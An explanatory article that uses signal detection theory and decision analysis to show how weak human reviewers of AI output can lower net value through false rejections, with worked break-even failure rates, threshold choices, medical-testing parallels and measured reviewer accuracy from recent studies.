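# When weak human reviewers make AI oversight worse through false rejections

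## Reviewing AI output as a detection task

A review gate is a step at which a person either accepts an AI system's output for use or rejects it. Organisations use such gates for AI-written advice and AI readings of medical scans, among other things, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. A gate is meant to stop failures, which are outputs the reviewer should reject. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for oversight drawn from computer science, psychology and law, warns that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. A reviewer who cannot tell good output from bad will let some failures through and reject some good work. When failures are rare, there is far more good work to reject, and the gate can do more harm than good.

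Caddy, an AI assistant, is a real example of a review gate. The British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence developed it with local branches of Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt, benefits and housing. When an adviser types in a client's question, Caddy searches government and Citizens Advice guidance and drafts an answer with links. *Introducing Caddy*, the developers' own description, says the draft goes to a supervisor before the adviser can see it. The supervisor can approve or edit the answer, according to Stanford Law School's account of the tool. The government's project page, *Caddy*, reports that in a first randomised trial 80% of responses were good enough to pass on without revision, and that the whole exchange took about four minutes. More than 40 local offices now use the tool. A later government page, *frontline services*, states that answers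 go to a human check "when needed".

Caddy's supervisors are experienced staff. Suppose instead that the person approving answers is a volunteer in their first month, or an office manager who knows the procedures but not benefits law. This reviewer has to accept or reject a fluent, well-formatted paragraph about whether a client's savings affect a housing payment. The paragraph may be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

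| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is a failure** | Caught failure | Missed failure |
| **Output is good** | False rejection | Accepted good output |

The catch rate, H, is the share of failures that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate, F, is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects. Both rates describe the reviewer. The base rate, p, is the share of reviewed outputs that are failures. It depends on the AI and the questions people ask it.

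### Discriminability and threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides, from uncertain evidence, whether something is there. Landy's introductory chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, starts with the example of a foggy night on which you think someone may be walking towards you. You hear what could be footsteps, see a faint outline and catch a trace of perfume. The theory assumes that the brain combines these into a single number for the strength of the evidence. This number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same.

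For the volunteer, the number is how suspicious an answer looks. It rises when a link is missing, a figure seems odd, or the answer conflicts with something the volunteer half remembers from training. Some correct answers look suspicious because the true rule is surprising, while an answer whose only error is a date can look fine.

When good answers are plotted by how suspicious they look to a reviewer, they form a bell curve. Failures form a second bell curve that overlaps the first but sits further to the right, because they look more suspicious on average. The standard version of signal detection theory gives both curves the same spread. The reviewer's discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer's verdicts carry no information. A weak reviewer is one whose d′ is low on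 the task at hand, regardless of credentials.

In the theory, the reviewer also has a threshold, a level of suspicion above which they reject the output. H is the share of the failure curve that lies to the right of the threshold, and F is the share of the good curve that does. Moving the threshold left catches more failures but also rejects more good work. Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids both kinds of mistake.

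Both quantities come straight from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves, the definition that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives. A value of zero is neutral. A reviewer with positive c wants more evidence of a fault before rejecting, and one with negative c rejects readily. Take the counts from an example that Landy works through, and read them as reviews: someone rejects 47 of 60 failures and 21 of 60 good outputs. H is 0.78 and F is 0.35, which gives d′ of about 1.17 and c of about −0.20. (Landy measures c from the peak of the no-signal curve and so gets a different number for the same behaviour. It is worth checking which convention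 an author uses before comparing values.)

The assumptions behind these formulas won't fully hold at a real gate. Failures in AI output probably vary more than good answers do, since some are glaring and others invisible. Reviewers' thresholds also drift over a session. Another problem is that reviewers may see few failures. If 5% of outputs are failures, a hundred reviews contain about five, and a reviewer who catches all five has a catch rate of 1, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a design for testing how well people work with AI, handles this by adding half a case to each count and estimating d′ over several tasks.

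The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, with one point for each possible threshold. A reviewer who rejects nothing is at the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero, and one who rejects everything is at the top right. At d′ = 0 the curve is a straight diagonal between these corners, and as d′ grows it bows towards the top left corner, where a perfect reviewer would be. Telling a reviewer to be stricter moves them along the same curve, while reaching a better curve requires more knowledge, better evidence or a different reviewer.

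Landy shows that the area under the curve equals the chance that an observer who sees one case of each kind side by side will pick correctly. For d′ = 1 the area is 0.76, so a reviewer shown one good answer and one failure would identify the failure about three times in four. This is considerably better than guessing but well short of expertise.

### One thousand outputs

People who evaluate medical screening tests use the same arithmetic under other names. They call H the sensitivity of a test, and one minus F its specificity. (Psychologists often use "sensitivity" for d′ instead, which causes endless confusion.) Screening has a further measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are right. For a review gate it is the share of rejections that are right:

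positive predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Positive predictive value depends on the base rate, so the same reviewer's can be fairly high on one stream of work and very low on another.

Suppose the volunteer reviews 1,000 AI-written answers, 5% of which are failures. With an illustrative d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold, the volunteer's H is about 0.69 and F about 0.31.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
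|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Good outputs | 293 | 657 | 950 |
| Total | 328 | 672 | 1,000 |

The volunteer catches 35 failures and misses 15, but also rejects 293 good answers, so roughly one rejection in nine is correct. Overall, the volunteer's verdicts are right 69% of the time. The AI alone was right 95% of the time, so accepting every answer unread would have been more accurate.

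The gate does lower the failure rate among the answers that get through, from 5% to a little over 2%. Whether that is worth rejecting 293 good answers depends on how much harm a failure does and on what the client gets in place of a rejected answer. Weighing the harm from a failure against the loss of a good answer gives a break-even base rate of failures, below which the gate lowers net value. The comparison of 95% with 69% leaves this out because it counts every mistake as equally bad.

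The volunteer could choose another threshold. With d′ still at 1, the same thousand answers come out like this:

| Threshold | Failures caught (of 50) | Good outputs rejected (of 950) | Share of rejections that are right | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects readily (c = −1) | 47 | 657 | 7% | 34% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 35 | 293 | 11% | 69% |
| Reluctant to reject (c = +1) | 15 | 63 | 20% | 90% |
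| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | none made | 95% |

A more able reviewer, with d′ = 2 and a neutral threshold, does better, catching 42 failures but still rejecting 151 good answers. Most of these rejections are wrong in large part because failures are rare. If half of the thousand answers were failures, the original volunteer, with no change in skill, would catch 346 of them and wrongly reject 154 good ones, so about two rejections in three would be right.

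### From radar to the oversight of AI

Radar researchers developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s (Anderson, 2015, *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*), and psychologists soon applied it to human decisions. David Green and John Swets gave it its classic form in their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Researchers have since used it to study baggage screeners, doctors reading medical images, and people who work with automated classifiers. Douer and Meyer (2019), who study the last group in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, note that the rare event is customarily called the signal, whether it is a pathology, a malfunction or a crime. At a review gate, the signal is therefore a failure in the output, and rejecting the output amounts to reporting a fault.

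Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the framework to human oversight of AI. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight, meaning oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using an AI system. Langer and colleagues argue that this depends on people reliably detecting errors, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They divide the ability to detect errors into sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, and response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they think they see. Features of the task, the AI system and the person can affect either one.

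An overseer with low sensitivity needs better information or more training, while one with an unhelpful response bias may need only a different instruction. An organisation that confuses the two problems may respond to a missed failure by urging its reviewers to be more careful, but if they are no better at telling good outputs from bad ones, they can only reject more of both.

Langer and colleagues also point out that unfairness has no agreed test, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses. Ordinary review gates have the same problem. If nobody has settled what makes an answer bad enough to reject, H and F have no definite values, and two reviewers who disagree may be applying different standards.

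### Accuracy scores and counts of caught errors

People most often defend a review gate by counting the errors it has caught. That count is nearly useless on its own, because a reviewer can raise it without any skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point with a mathematical model of checking, in which rejecting everything would detect every error if false alarms had no limit or penalty. Peh and colleagues apply the lesson to testing people, noting that a test which scores only hits "rewards suspicion". Their remedy is to include true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors, and to pass only candidates who correct the errors and leave the true statements alone.

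An accuracy score does count false rejections, but it mixes them with everything else. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show how misleading the mixture can be. Their overseers were five AI models, so the result is about the measure rather than about human reviewers. Each model had to accept or reject an assistant's recommendation of a restaurant, which either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. The review that exposed the fault was always on display. The researchers varied how elaborate an account of its own checking the assistant supplied. With no account, the overseers caught 99% of the bad recommendations and rejected 39% of the good ones. With a detailed account they caught all of the bad ones and rejected 60% of the good ones. (This was the version in which nothing marked which restaurant each review described; labels cut the false rejections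 sharply.)

Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but the overseers did not become worse at telling good from bad. Their d′, which measures that ability, was 2.42 before and 2.66 after. The whole loss came from a shift in the threshold towards rejecting, concentrated in three of the five models. The result also looks better than it would if failures were rarer, because half of the recommendations in the experiment were bad. At a base rate of 5%, overseers with the same rates as in the detailed-account condition would catch 50 failures and reject 570 good outputs in every thousand.

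A reviewer's threshold can also shift without a change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received an AI recommendation said "yes" on less evidence than those who worked alone, and so made a different mix of mistakes. Knowledge of the task helped people distinguish sets that contained the theme from those that didn't, but it did not protect them from the shift.

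An organisation learns even less from the share of outputs that a gate accepts. Suppose a reviewer passes 800 of an AI's 1,000 answers unchanged and sends back the other 200. If the reviewer is perfect and the AI fails one time in five, all 200 rejections are right. If the reviewer has d′ = 1 and the AI fails one time in twenty, about 27 of the rejections are right and the other 173 are good answers. The log of decisions looks the same in both cases. To tell which case applies, an organisation has to take a sample of the rejected answers, and of the accepted ones, to somebody who can judge whether they were good.

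## The failure rate below which review loses value

The volunteer who reviews 1,000 answers at a 5% failure rate stops 35 failures and rejects 293 good answers. Whether this leaves clients better off depends on the value assigned to each outcome. Let L be the value gained when the reviewer stops a failure, C the value lost when the reviewer rejects a good output, and k the value of the resources used in one review, mostly the reviewer's time. All three must be measured in the same unit, and C is a convenient one.

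### Net value per output

With base rate p, catch rate H and false rejection rate F, stopped failures bring in pHL per output on average and false rejections cost (1 − p)FC. Each review costs k whatever the verdict. Compared with accepting everything unread, the gate is therefore worth

net value per output = pHL − (1 − p)FC − k

The sum leaves out accepted outputs, including failures the reviewer misses, because they would have gone out even without a gate.

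Suppose that stopping a failure is worth ten good answers (L = 10C) and that review is free. Per thousand outputs, the volunteer stops 34.6 failures (before rounding), worth 346C, and loses good answers worth 293C, so the gate gains 53C. If stopping a failure is worth only five good answers, the gate loses 120C. The gate breaks even when L is about 8.5C (293C divided by 34.6).

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025), a paper on medical testing, traces the first two terms of the formula to an 1884 article on tornado forecasts by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce took the profit from correctly predicted tornadoes and subtracted the loss from false predictions.

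*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) measured correct and false rejections by AI reviewers. In the experiment, one AI model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own answers, it caught more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from a different family of models caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

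Self-review did little damage in that experiment, mainly because the answering model repeated its correct answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. It switched to a wrong answer after the other three. If it had switched every time, accuracy would have been lower than with no review. In the formula, C is close to zero for a false rejection that doesn't change the answer.

### The break-even base rate

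To find the failure rate at which the gate neither gains nor loses, set the net value to zero and collect the terms in p:

p(HL + FC) = FC + k

p* = (FC + k) / (HL + FC)

When the AI's failure rate is below p*, the gate lowers net value. The numerator, FC + k, is how much the gate would lower net value per output if the AI never failed, since any rejection would then be of good work.

In one simple case, the break-even base rate p* equals the reviewer's own error rate. A reviewer with a neutral threshold errs equally often on both kinds of output, so H = 1 − F and the reviewer's overall error rate is F regardless of how often the AI errs. If the stakes are equal (L = C) and review is free, then p* = F / (1 − F + F) = F, so review helps only where the AI errs more often than the reviewer. The volunteer is wrong 31% of the time, so the AI would have to be wrong more than 31% of the time for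 the volunteer's review to help.

Unequal stakes change this a great deal. With free review and a neutral threshold, the break-even base rates are:

| Reviewer | L = C | L = 10C | L = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0.5 | 40% | 6.3% | 0.67% |
| d′ = 1 | 31% | 4.3% | 0.44% |
| d′ = 2 | 16% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| d′ = 3 | 6.7% | 0.71% | 0.07% |

A tenfold increase in the loss from each failure lowers p* by about as much as replacing a reviewer who is right 60% of the time (d′ = 0.5) with one who is right 93% of the time (d′ = 3). An organisation that has measured its reviewers carefully but only guessed at L/C may therefore get p* wrong by a factor of ten.

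As the AI improves, review becomes less valuable even if the reviewer's ability stays the same. With d′ = 1, L = 10C and a 10% failure rate, the reviewer stops 69 failures in a thousand outputs and rejects 278 good ones, a net gain of about 414C. The gain falls to 53C at a 5% failure rate and disappears at 4.3%. At 1%, the reviewer stops seven of the ten failures and rejects 305 good outputs, a net loss of about 236C. The organisation may not notice the change, because total rejections have only fallen from 347 to 312.

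Reviewing takes resources, which raises all these figures. If each review uses resources worth a tenth of a good answer, the same reviewer's break-even rate rises from 4.3% to 5.7%. Even a perfect reviewer, with H = 1 and F = 0, has a break-even rate of p* = k/L, so perfect review still loses value when failures are rare enough or do little enough harm.

### The best threshold

A reviewer who knew p, L and C would seldom choose a neutral threshold, although it simplifies the calculation. If the reviewer's evidence gives an output a probability q of being a failure, rejecting it gains qL and loses (1 − q)C on average, so it is worth rejecting only when q is above C / (C + L). *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* works this out for a cancer model. On its scale, an unneeded intervention loses 5 and a needed one gains 80, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

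Bayes' rule turns this into a rule about evidence. The likelihood ratio of a given level of suspicion is how many times more often failures look that suspicious than good outputs do. The odds that an output is a failure are the odds before looking, p / (1 − p), multiplied by this ratio. The reviewer should therefore reject only when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)C / (pL)

Peh and colleagues give the same rule for people who check AI work. In their version, L is the value of a hit plus the loss from a miss, and C is the value of leaving correct content alone plus the loss from a false alarm. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) also combines this rule with a separate discriminability and threshold for the person and for the machine.

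With two bell curves of equal spread, the rule becomes a position for the criterion:

c = ln[(1 − p)C / (pL)] / d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) derive the equal-stakes case in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. Because d′ is in the denominator, a weaker reviewer's threshold should be further from neutral. A neutral threshold is best only when pL = (1 − p)C, which means L = 19C at a 5% failure rate and L = 99C at 1%. Smits (2010) raises the same problem in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. Medical researchers often choose a test's cut-off by maximising H − F, known as Youden's J. This assumes a cost ratio that changes with how common the disease is, whether or not anyone thinks that ratio is right.

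Free review with the best threshold never does worse than accepting everything or rejecting everything. Let g be the expected gain from rejecting an output, given how suspicious it looks, so that g = qL − (1 − q)C. The best rule is to reject when g is positive and accept otherwise, which gains the larger of g and zero on each output. Accepting everything gains zero on each output, and rejecting everything gains g. Since the rule does at least as well as both on each output, it does at least as well on average. This holds without assuming bell curves or a minimum level of skill. For a reviewer with d′ = 0, g is the same for every output, so the rule reduces to accepting everything or rejecting everything, whichever is better.

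A review gate can lower net value only if the reviewer's threshold is wrong for the failure rate and the stakes, or if the review uses more resources than its verdicts are worth.

The best threshold can be so high that the reviewer rejects almost nothing. With d′ = 1, a 1% failure rate and equal stakes, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 99 to justify a rejection, which puts c at about 4.6. An ideal reviewer using this threshold would reject about four outputs in ten million and catch one failure in every 47,000, so in practice the best policy is to accept everything.

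With L = 10C the ideal reviewer does a little more. Per 1,000 outputs, a reviewer with d′ = 1 achieves:

| Failure rate | Net value, neutral threshold | Failures caught, best threshold | Good outputs rejected, best threshold | Net value, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +414C | 73 of 100 | 312 of 900 | +416C |
| 5% | +53C | 22 of 50 | 120 of 950 | +101C |
| 2% | −164C | 3 of 20 | 18 of 980 | +10C |
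| 1% | −236C | 0.4 of 10 | 3 of 990 | +1C |

At a 10% failure rate the neutral threshold is almost ideal, but at 1% it is badly wrong. The last column also shows that the proof offers limited reassurance. At a 1% failure rate, the best verdicts this reviewer can give are worth about one good answer per thousand outputs, so the gate loses value if the time spent on a single review is worth more than a thousandth of a good answer. If that time is worth a tenth of a good answer, the ideal weak reviewer only breaks even at a failure rate of about 5%. When failures are rare, moving a weak reviewer's threshold can remove most of the harm, but it leaves almost no benefit to justify reviews that take minutes.

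A threshold can also go out of date. Suppose the reviewer chooses the ideal threshold for an AI that fails 10% of the time and keeps it after the failure rate drops to 1%. The gate then loses about 270C per thousand outputs, a worse result than the neutral threshold would give.

Another approach is to limit false rejections without estimating how much harm they do. The checking model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* fixes the false-alarm rate, then maximizes detection given the evidence. If a reviewer with d′ = 1 may reject no more than 5% of good outputs, the catch rate falls from 69% to 26%, but at L = 10C the break-even base rate also falls, from 4.3% to 1.9%. A reviewer with d′ = 2 and a neutral threshold breaks even at about the same rate.

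### Testing thresholds and decision curves in medicine

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to test a patient. The disease corresponds to a failure, the treatment to a rejection and the test to the review. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed that a test is worth doing only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

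Böttcher and Felder write the testing threshold in terms of sensitivity, specificity, the benefit of treating the sick, the loss from treating the healthy, and the cost and harm of the test. With the names changed, it is exactly p*. Their upper threshold, in the notation used here, is

[(1 − F)C − k] / [(1 − F)C + (1 − H)L]

Above this rate, discarding every output unread, which in practice means not using the AI for that work, is better than relying on the reviewer. For the volunteer with a neutral threshold, free review and L = 10C, the two limits are 4.3% and 18%. With d′ = 0.5 they are 6.3% and 13%, and at d′ = 0 they meet at 9.1%. A weak reviewer is therefore useful only when the AI's failure rate falls between the two limits, and this range narrows as d′ falls.

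Published testing thresholds vary widely, as do the stakes. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* calculates a threshold of 2.0% for suspected acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* concludes that doctors who insist on missing fewer than 2% of cases may do more harm than good by over-investigating.

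Tuberculosis shows the effect of the stakes more clearly because the test stays the same. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review by De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), reports thresholds that another team inferred from South African clinicians' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. For a stable hospital patient, a rapid genetic test was worth doing if the probability of TB was above 8.2%. For an unstable patient, who might die if the doctor missed the disease, the threshold was 0.08%. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from how the clinicians weighed a missed case against needless treatment.

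De Rooij and colleagues also found that people can disagree widely about this weighing. Calculations from death rates and side effects suggest treating for TB once its probability reaches 2–3%, but most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. The first range implies that failing to treat a patient with TB is about 30 to 50 times as bad as treating a patient without it, and the second implies that it is one to four times as bad. De Rooij and colleagues think regret may explain part of the gap, since doctors seem to give more weight to a death they cause by treating than to one they fail to prevent.

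Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, is a way to proceed without settling the ratio first. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain it in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. They define the net benefit of a test as

net benefit = pH − (1 − p)Fw

where w is the odds at the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. This is the net value formula without k, divided by L, with w standing for C/L. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The analyst plots net benefit over a range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold, next to the results of treating everyone and treating no one.

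Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical study in which 10% of the men have high-grade prostate cancer and a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 men, the test finds 40 cancers and sends 90 men without high-grade cancer for a biopsy. If finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies, those 90 biopsies cancel out ten of the cancers found, which leaves a net benefit of 30 cancers per thousand men. Giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of zero. But for patients who would accept 19 unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, the net benefit is about 35 with the test and about 53 with biopsies for everyone, so these patients should skip the test and have a biopsy.

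The guide shows how a test that discriminates better than chance can still do harm, using the example of a prediction model whose risk estimates have been divided by ten. The model still ranks patients as well as before, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer is told that his risk is 4% and decides against a biopsy. Like his doctor, a reviewer with a misplaced threshold has good evidence but acts on it at the wrong point.

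Böttcher and Felder show that when a medical test is free, the highest threshold probability at which it is still worth using equals its positive predictive value. For a gate, free review therefore raises net value only if the share of rejections that are right is greater than C / (C + L). With L = 10C, more than one rejection in eleven has to be right. An organisation can check this from a sample of rejected outputs, without estimating p or d′. When review isn't free, k is hard to express in the same units as harm to a client. For medical tests, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would put through a perfect test to find one true case, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. Similarly, a manager who would have a perfect reviewer read 200 answers to stop one failure has set k/L at 0.5%.

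### Break-even rules for AI review from 2026

Several researchers reached break-even rules for the review of AI output in 2026. They differ mostly in what they assume about the reviewer.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. A separate rule sends some days to a reviewer, whose decision replaces the classifier's. They prove that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on those days, which here meant being right more than 93.05% of the time. Overall accuracy was 92.7% without review, 91.3% with a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. In a yes-or-no task, overturning an answer either makes a right one wrong or a wrong one right, so L equals C when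 only accuracy counts. The result is therefore the special case in which the reviewer has to err less often than the AI.

Yu and colleagues then assigned penalties of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. Under these penalties, a reviewer who was right 70% of the time helped only in comparison with a classifier whose threshold was badly set. Adding the reviewer lowered accuracy to 84% but cut the average daily penalty from about 2.6 to 1.56. Adjusting the threshold to suit the penalties, with no reviewer, cut it to 0.60. When the penalty for a missed warm day was just 5, the average was slightly higher with perfect review than with none (0.275 against 0.268).

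Lonkar (2026) proposes a "loss-sensitive" rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Accepting a reading unseen costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs k plus rL, where r is the chance that the reading is still wrong after review. Review therefore pays only if

p > r + k/L

If a reviewer leaves 2% of readings wrong and a review costs 1% of the loss from an error, the software has to be wrong more than 3% of the time for review to be worthwhile. But the share left wrong, r, combines failures that the reviewer missed with good readings that the reviewer spoiled, in proportions that depend on the software's failure rate, p. Suppose a reviewer has d′ = 1 and is reluctant to reject (c = +1). On a test in which half the items are wrong, this reviewer leaves 38% wrong, which suggests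 that even free review is not worthwhile at a failure rate of 30%. On a real stream with that failure rate, the reviewer would leave only 25% wrong, so free review would be worthwhile. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers change correct output, and with that figure one can use H and F in place of r.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) leaves out false rejections. In its setup, the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person "whom we assume to be perfect". The value of reviewing a case is then the chance that the machine is wrong, which is never negative, so the only reason to limit review is reviewers' time. If the reviewer is right 69% of the time, the value is instead 0.69 minus the machine's chance of being right. Sending this reviewer a case that the machine has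 an 80% chance of getting right lowers the chance of a correct decision by 11 percentage points. Assuming perfect reviewers does little harm when they are experts, but a manager who used this framework to plan a review gate staffed by volunteers would send them far too many cases.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, models checking as a search in which the worker reads a draft for as long as it seems worthwhile. If there is a defect, finding it takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while missing it loses 600 minutes later. Checking saves time only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are defective. But the worker in this model never reworks a sound draft. The break-even rate is also 0.85% for a perfect reviewer who spends a flat five minutes on every draft, but it rises to about 2% for a reviewer with d′ =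 1 and a neutral threshold, who also has 31% of the sound drafts redone at ten minutes each.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the highest price at which sending uncertain cases to a person is worthwhile. For a gate that reviews everything, that price is pHL − (1 − p)FC. If it is negative, following the reviewer's verdicts leaves the organisation worse off even when review is free.

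### Assumptions

All of these calculations treat p as known, but measuring a small failure rate takes a lot of checking by someone competent. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 0.85%, a worker would have to audit 352 drafts and find no defects. Lonkar puts the number at about 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The audit would have to be repeated for a new version of the AI or a new kind of question. Mistaken beliefs about p also do harm. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that a drafting model erred one-tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

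An average failure rate can also hide a lot of variation. An AI that fails 2% of the time overall may fail 10% of the time on questions about savings and housing payments, which is one reason to review only some of its answers.

The assumption that both curves are equally wide matters most for the claim that an ideal weak reviewer rejects almost nothing when failures are rare. Suppose failures vary twice as much as good outputs, with the peaks still one standard deviation of the good outputs apart. Some failures then look far worse than any good answer would. For example, a reviewer who knows no benefits law can still safely reject an answer that is in the wrong language or breaks off mid-sentence. At a 1% failure rate and equal stakes, the ideal reviewer would catch about 11% of failures and reject only one good output in 4,000.

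The formula also assumes a single kind of failure, with one catch rate and one value of L. If reviewers catch trivial failures more often than serious ones, using averages will overstate the value of review. Suppose 4% of answers have a cosmetic fault worth 1C to stop, and the reviewer catches 80% of them. Another 1% misstate the law, which is worth 46C to stop, and the reviewer catches 20% of those. The average failure is then worth 10C, and the overall catch rate is 68%. With these averages and a false rejection rate of 31%, the formula gives a gain of about 46C per thousand outputs. Counting the two kinds separately gives a loss of about 170C, because most of the value is in stopping the serious failures, which the reviewer mostly misses. For very severe failures, L can be so large that it outweighs the other terms, and the catch rate to measure is the one for those failures.

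## How well people tell good AI output from bad

The break-even rates so far rest on assumed values of d′ between 0.5 and 3. Measured values from experiments in 2025 and 2026 range from about 0.4 for paid online raters on tasks that AI models find hard, through about 1.1 for teachers checking an AI's marking, to about 2 for reviewers with a written checklist. These values are rough because they come from rates pooled over many people and items. Pooling people who use different thresholds usually gives a d′ somewhat below that of a typical member of the group.

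### Online raters on safety tasks

In the largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. They came from the pool of people who do AI-related tasks on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Depending on the item, they judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, or which of two AI replies a user had preferred, or they answered a question testing factual or cultural knowledge. Three people answered each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

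The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that both people and AI could make mistakes. Committees working without AI help were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The two often erred on different items. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of all items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

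Suppose that the committee's answer overrules Sonnet's whenever they differ. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and the committee put 36.7% of those errors right. It also overruled 23.7% of Sonnet's correct answers. Taken as H and F, these rates give a d′ of about 0.4. The true value is probably a little higher, because some questions had more than two possible answers. A committee that disagreed with a wrong answer but gave another wrong one counts here as having missed the error. (The raters hadn't seen Sonnet's answers, so strictly speaking they were answering questions, not reviewing.)

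If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer are equally bad, and ignoring the effort of review, these rates mean that letting reviewers overrule the model improves accuracy only when the model fails more than 39% of the time. Sonnet failed less often than that, even on items chosen for their difficulty, so letting the committee overrule it would have lowered accuracy by almost three points.

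Most review gates have one reviewer, and individuals did worse than committees. On questions that required looking up facts, individual raters were right 71.2% of the time and committees 80.4%. When judging whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously during a long task, individuals scored 56.0% and committees 61.0%.

People did much better with the robot. Committees working alone judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly. Shi and colleagues give no matching figure for safe plans, so we can only guess at d′. Committees were right on 84.7% of the robot items in the test set. If half of those items were detailed unsafe plans and the rest were safe plans, accuracy on the safe ones was about 80% and d′ was about 2.1.

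Counts of disagreements on the robot tasks, excluding plans with many steps, better approximate the effect of requiring human approval. Of the tasks Sonnet would have carried out, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones and wrongly refused 15 safe ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that carried out fewer unsafe tasks, they correctly refused 20 and wrongly refused 14. The Sonnet figures look favorable partly because unsafe tasks were common in this dataset. If they had been a tenth as common, the same reviewers would have stopped about five unsafe tasks and still refused 15 safe ones.

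### What AI assistance changed

Shi and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares each method with unassisted committees. The false rejection rates and d′ are derived from the published accuracies, assuming as before that the committee overrules the model.

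| Committee | Model overruled | Model's errors put right | Model's correct answers overruled | d′ | Committee accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% | 0.4 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Shown candidate answers | Sonnet | 20.6% | 16.4% | 0.2 | 61.7% | 65.3% |
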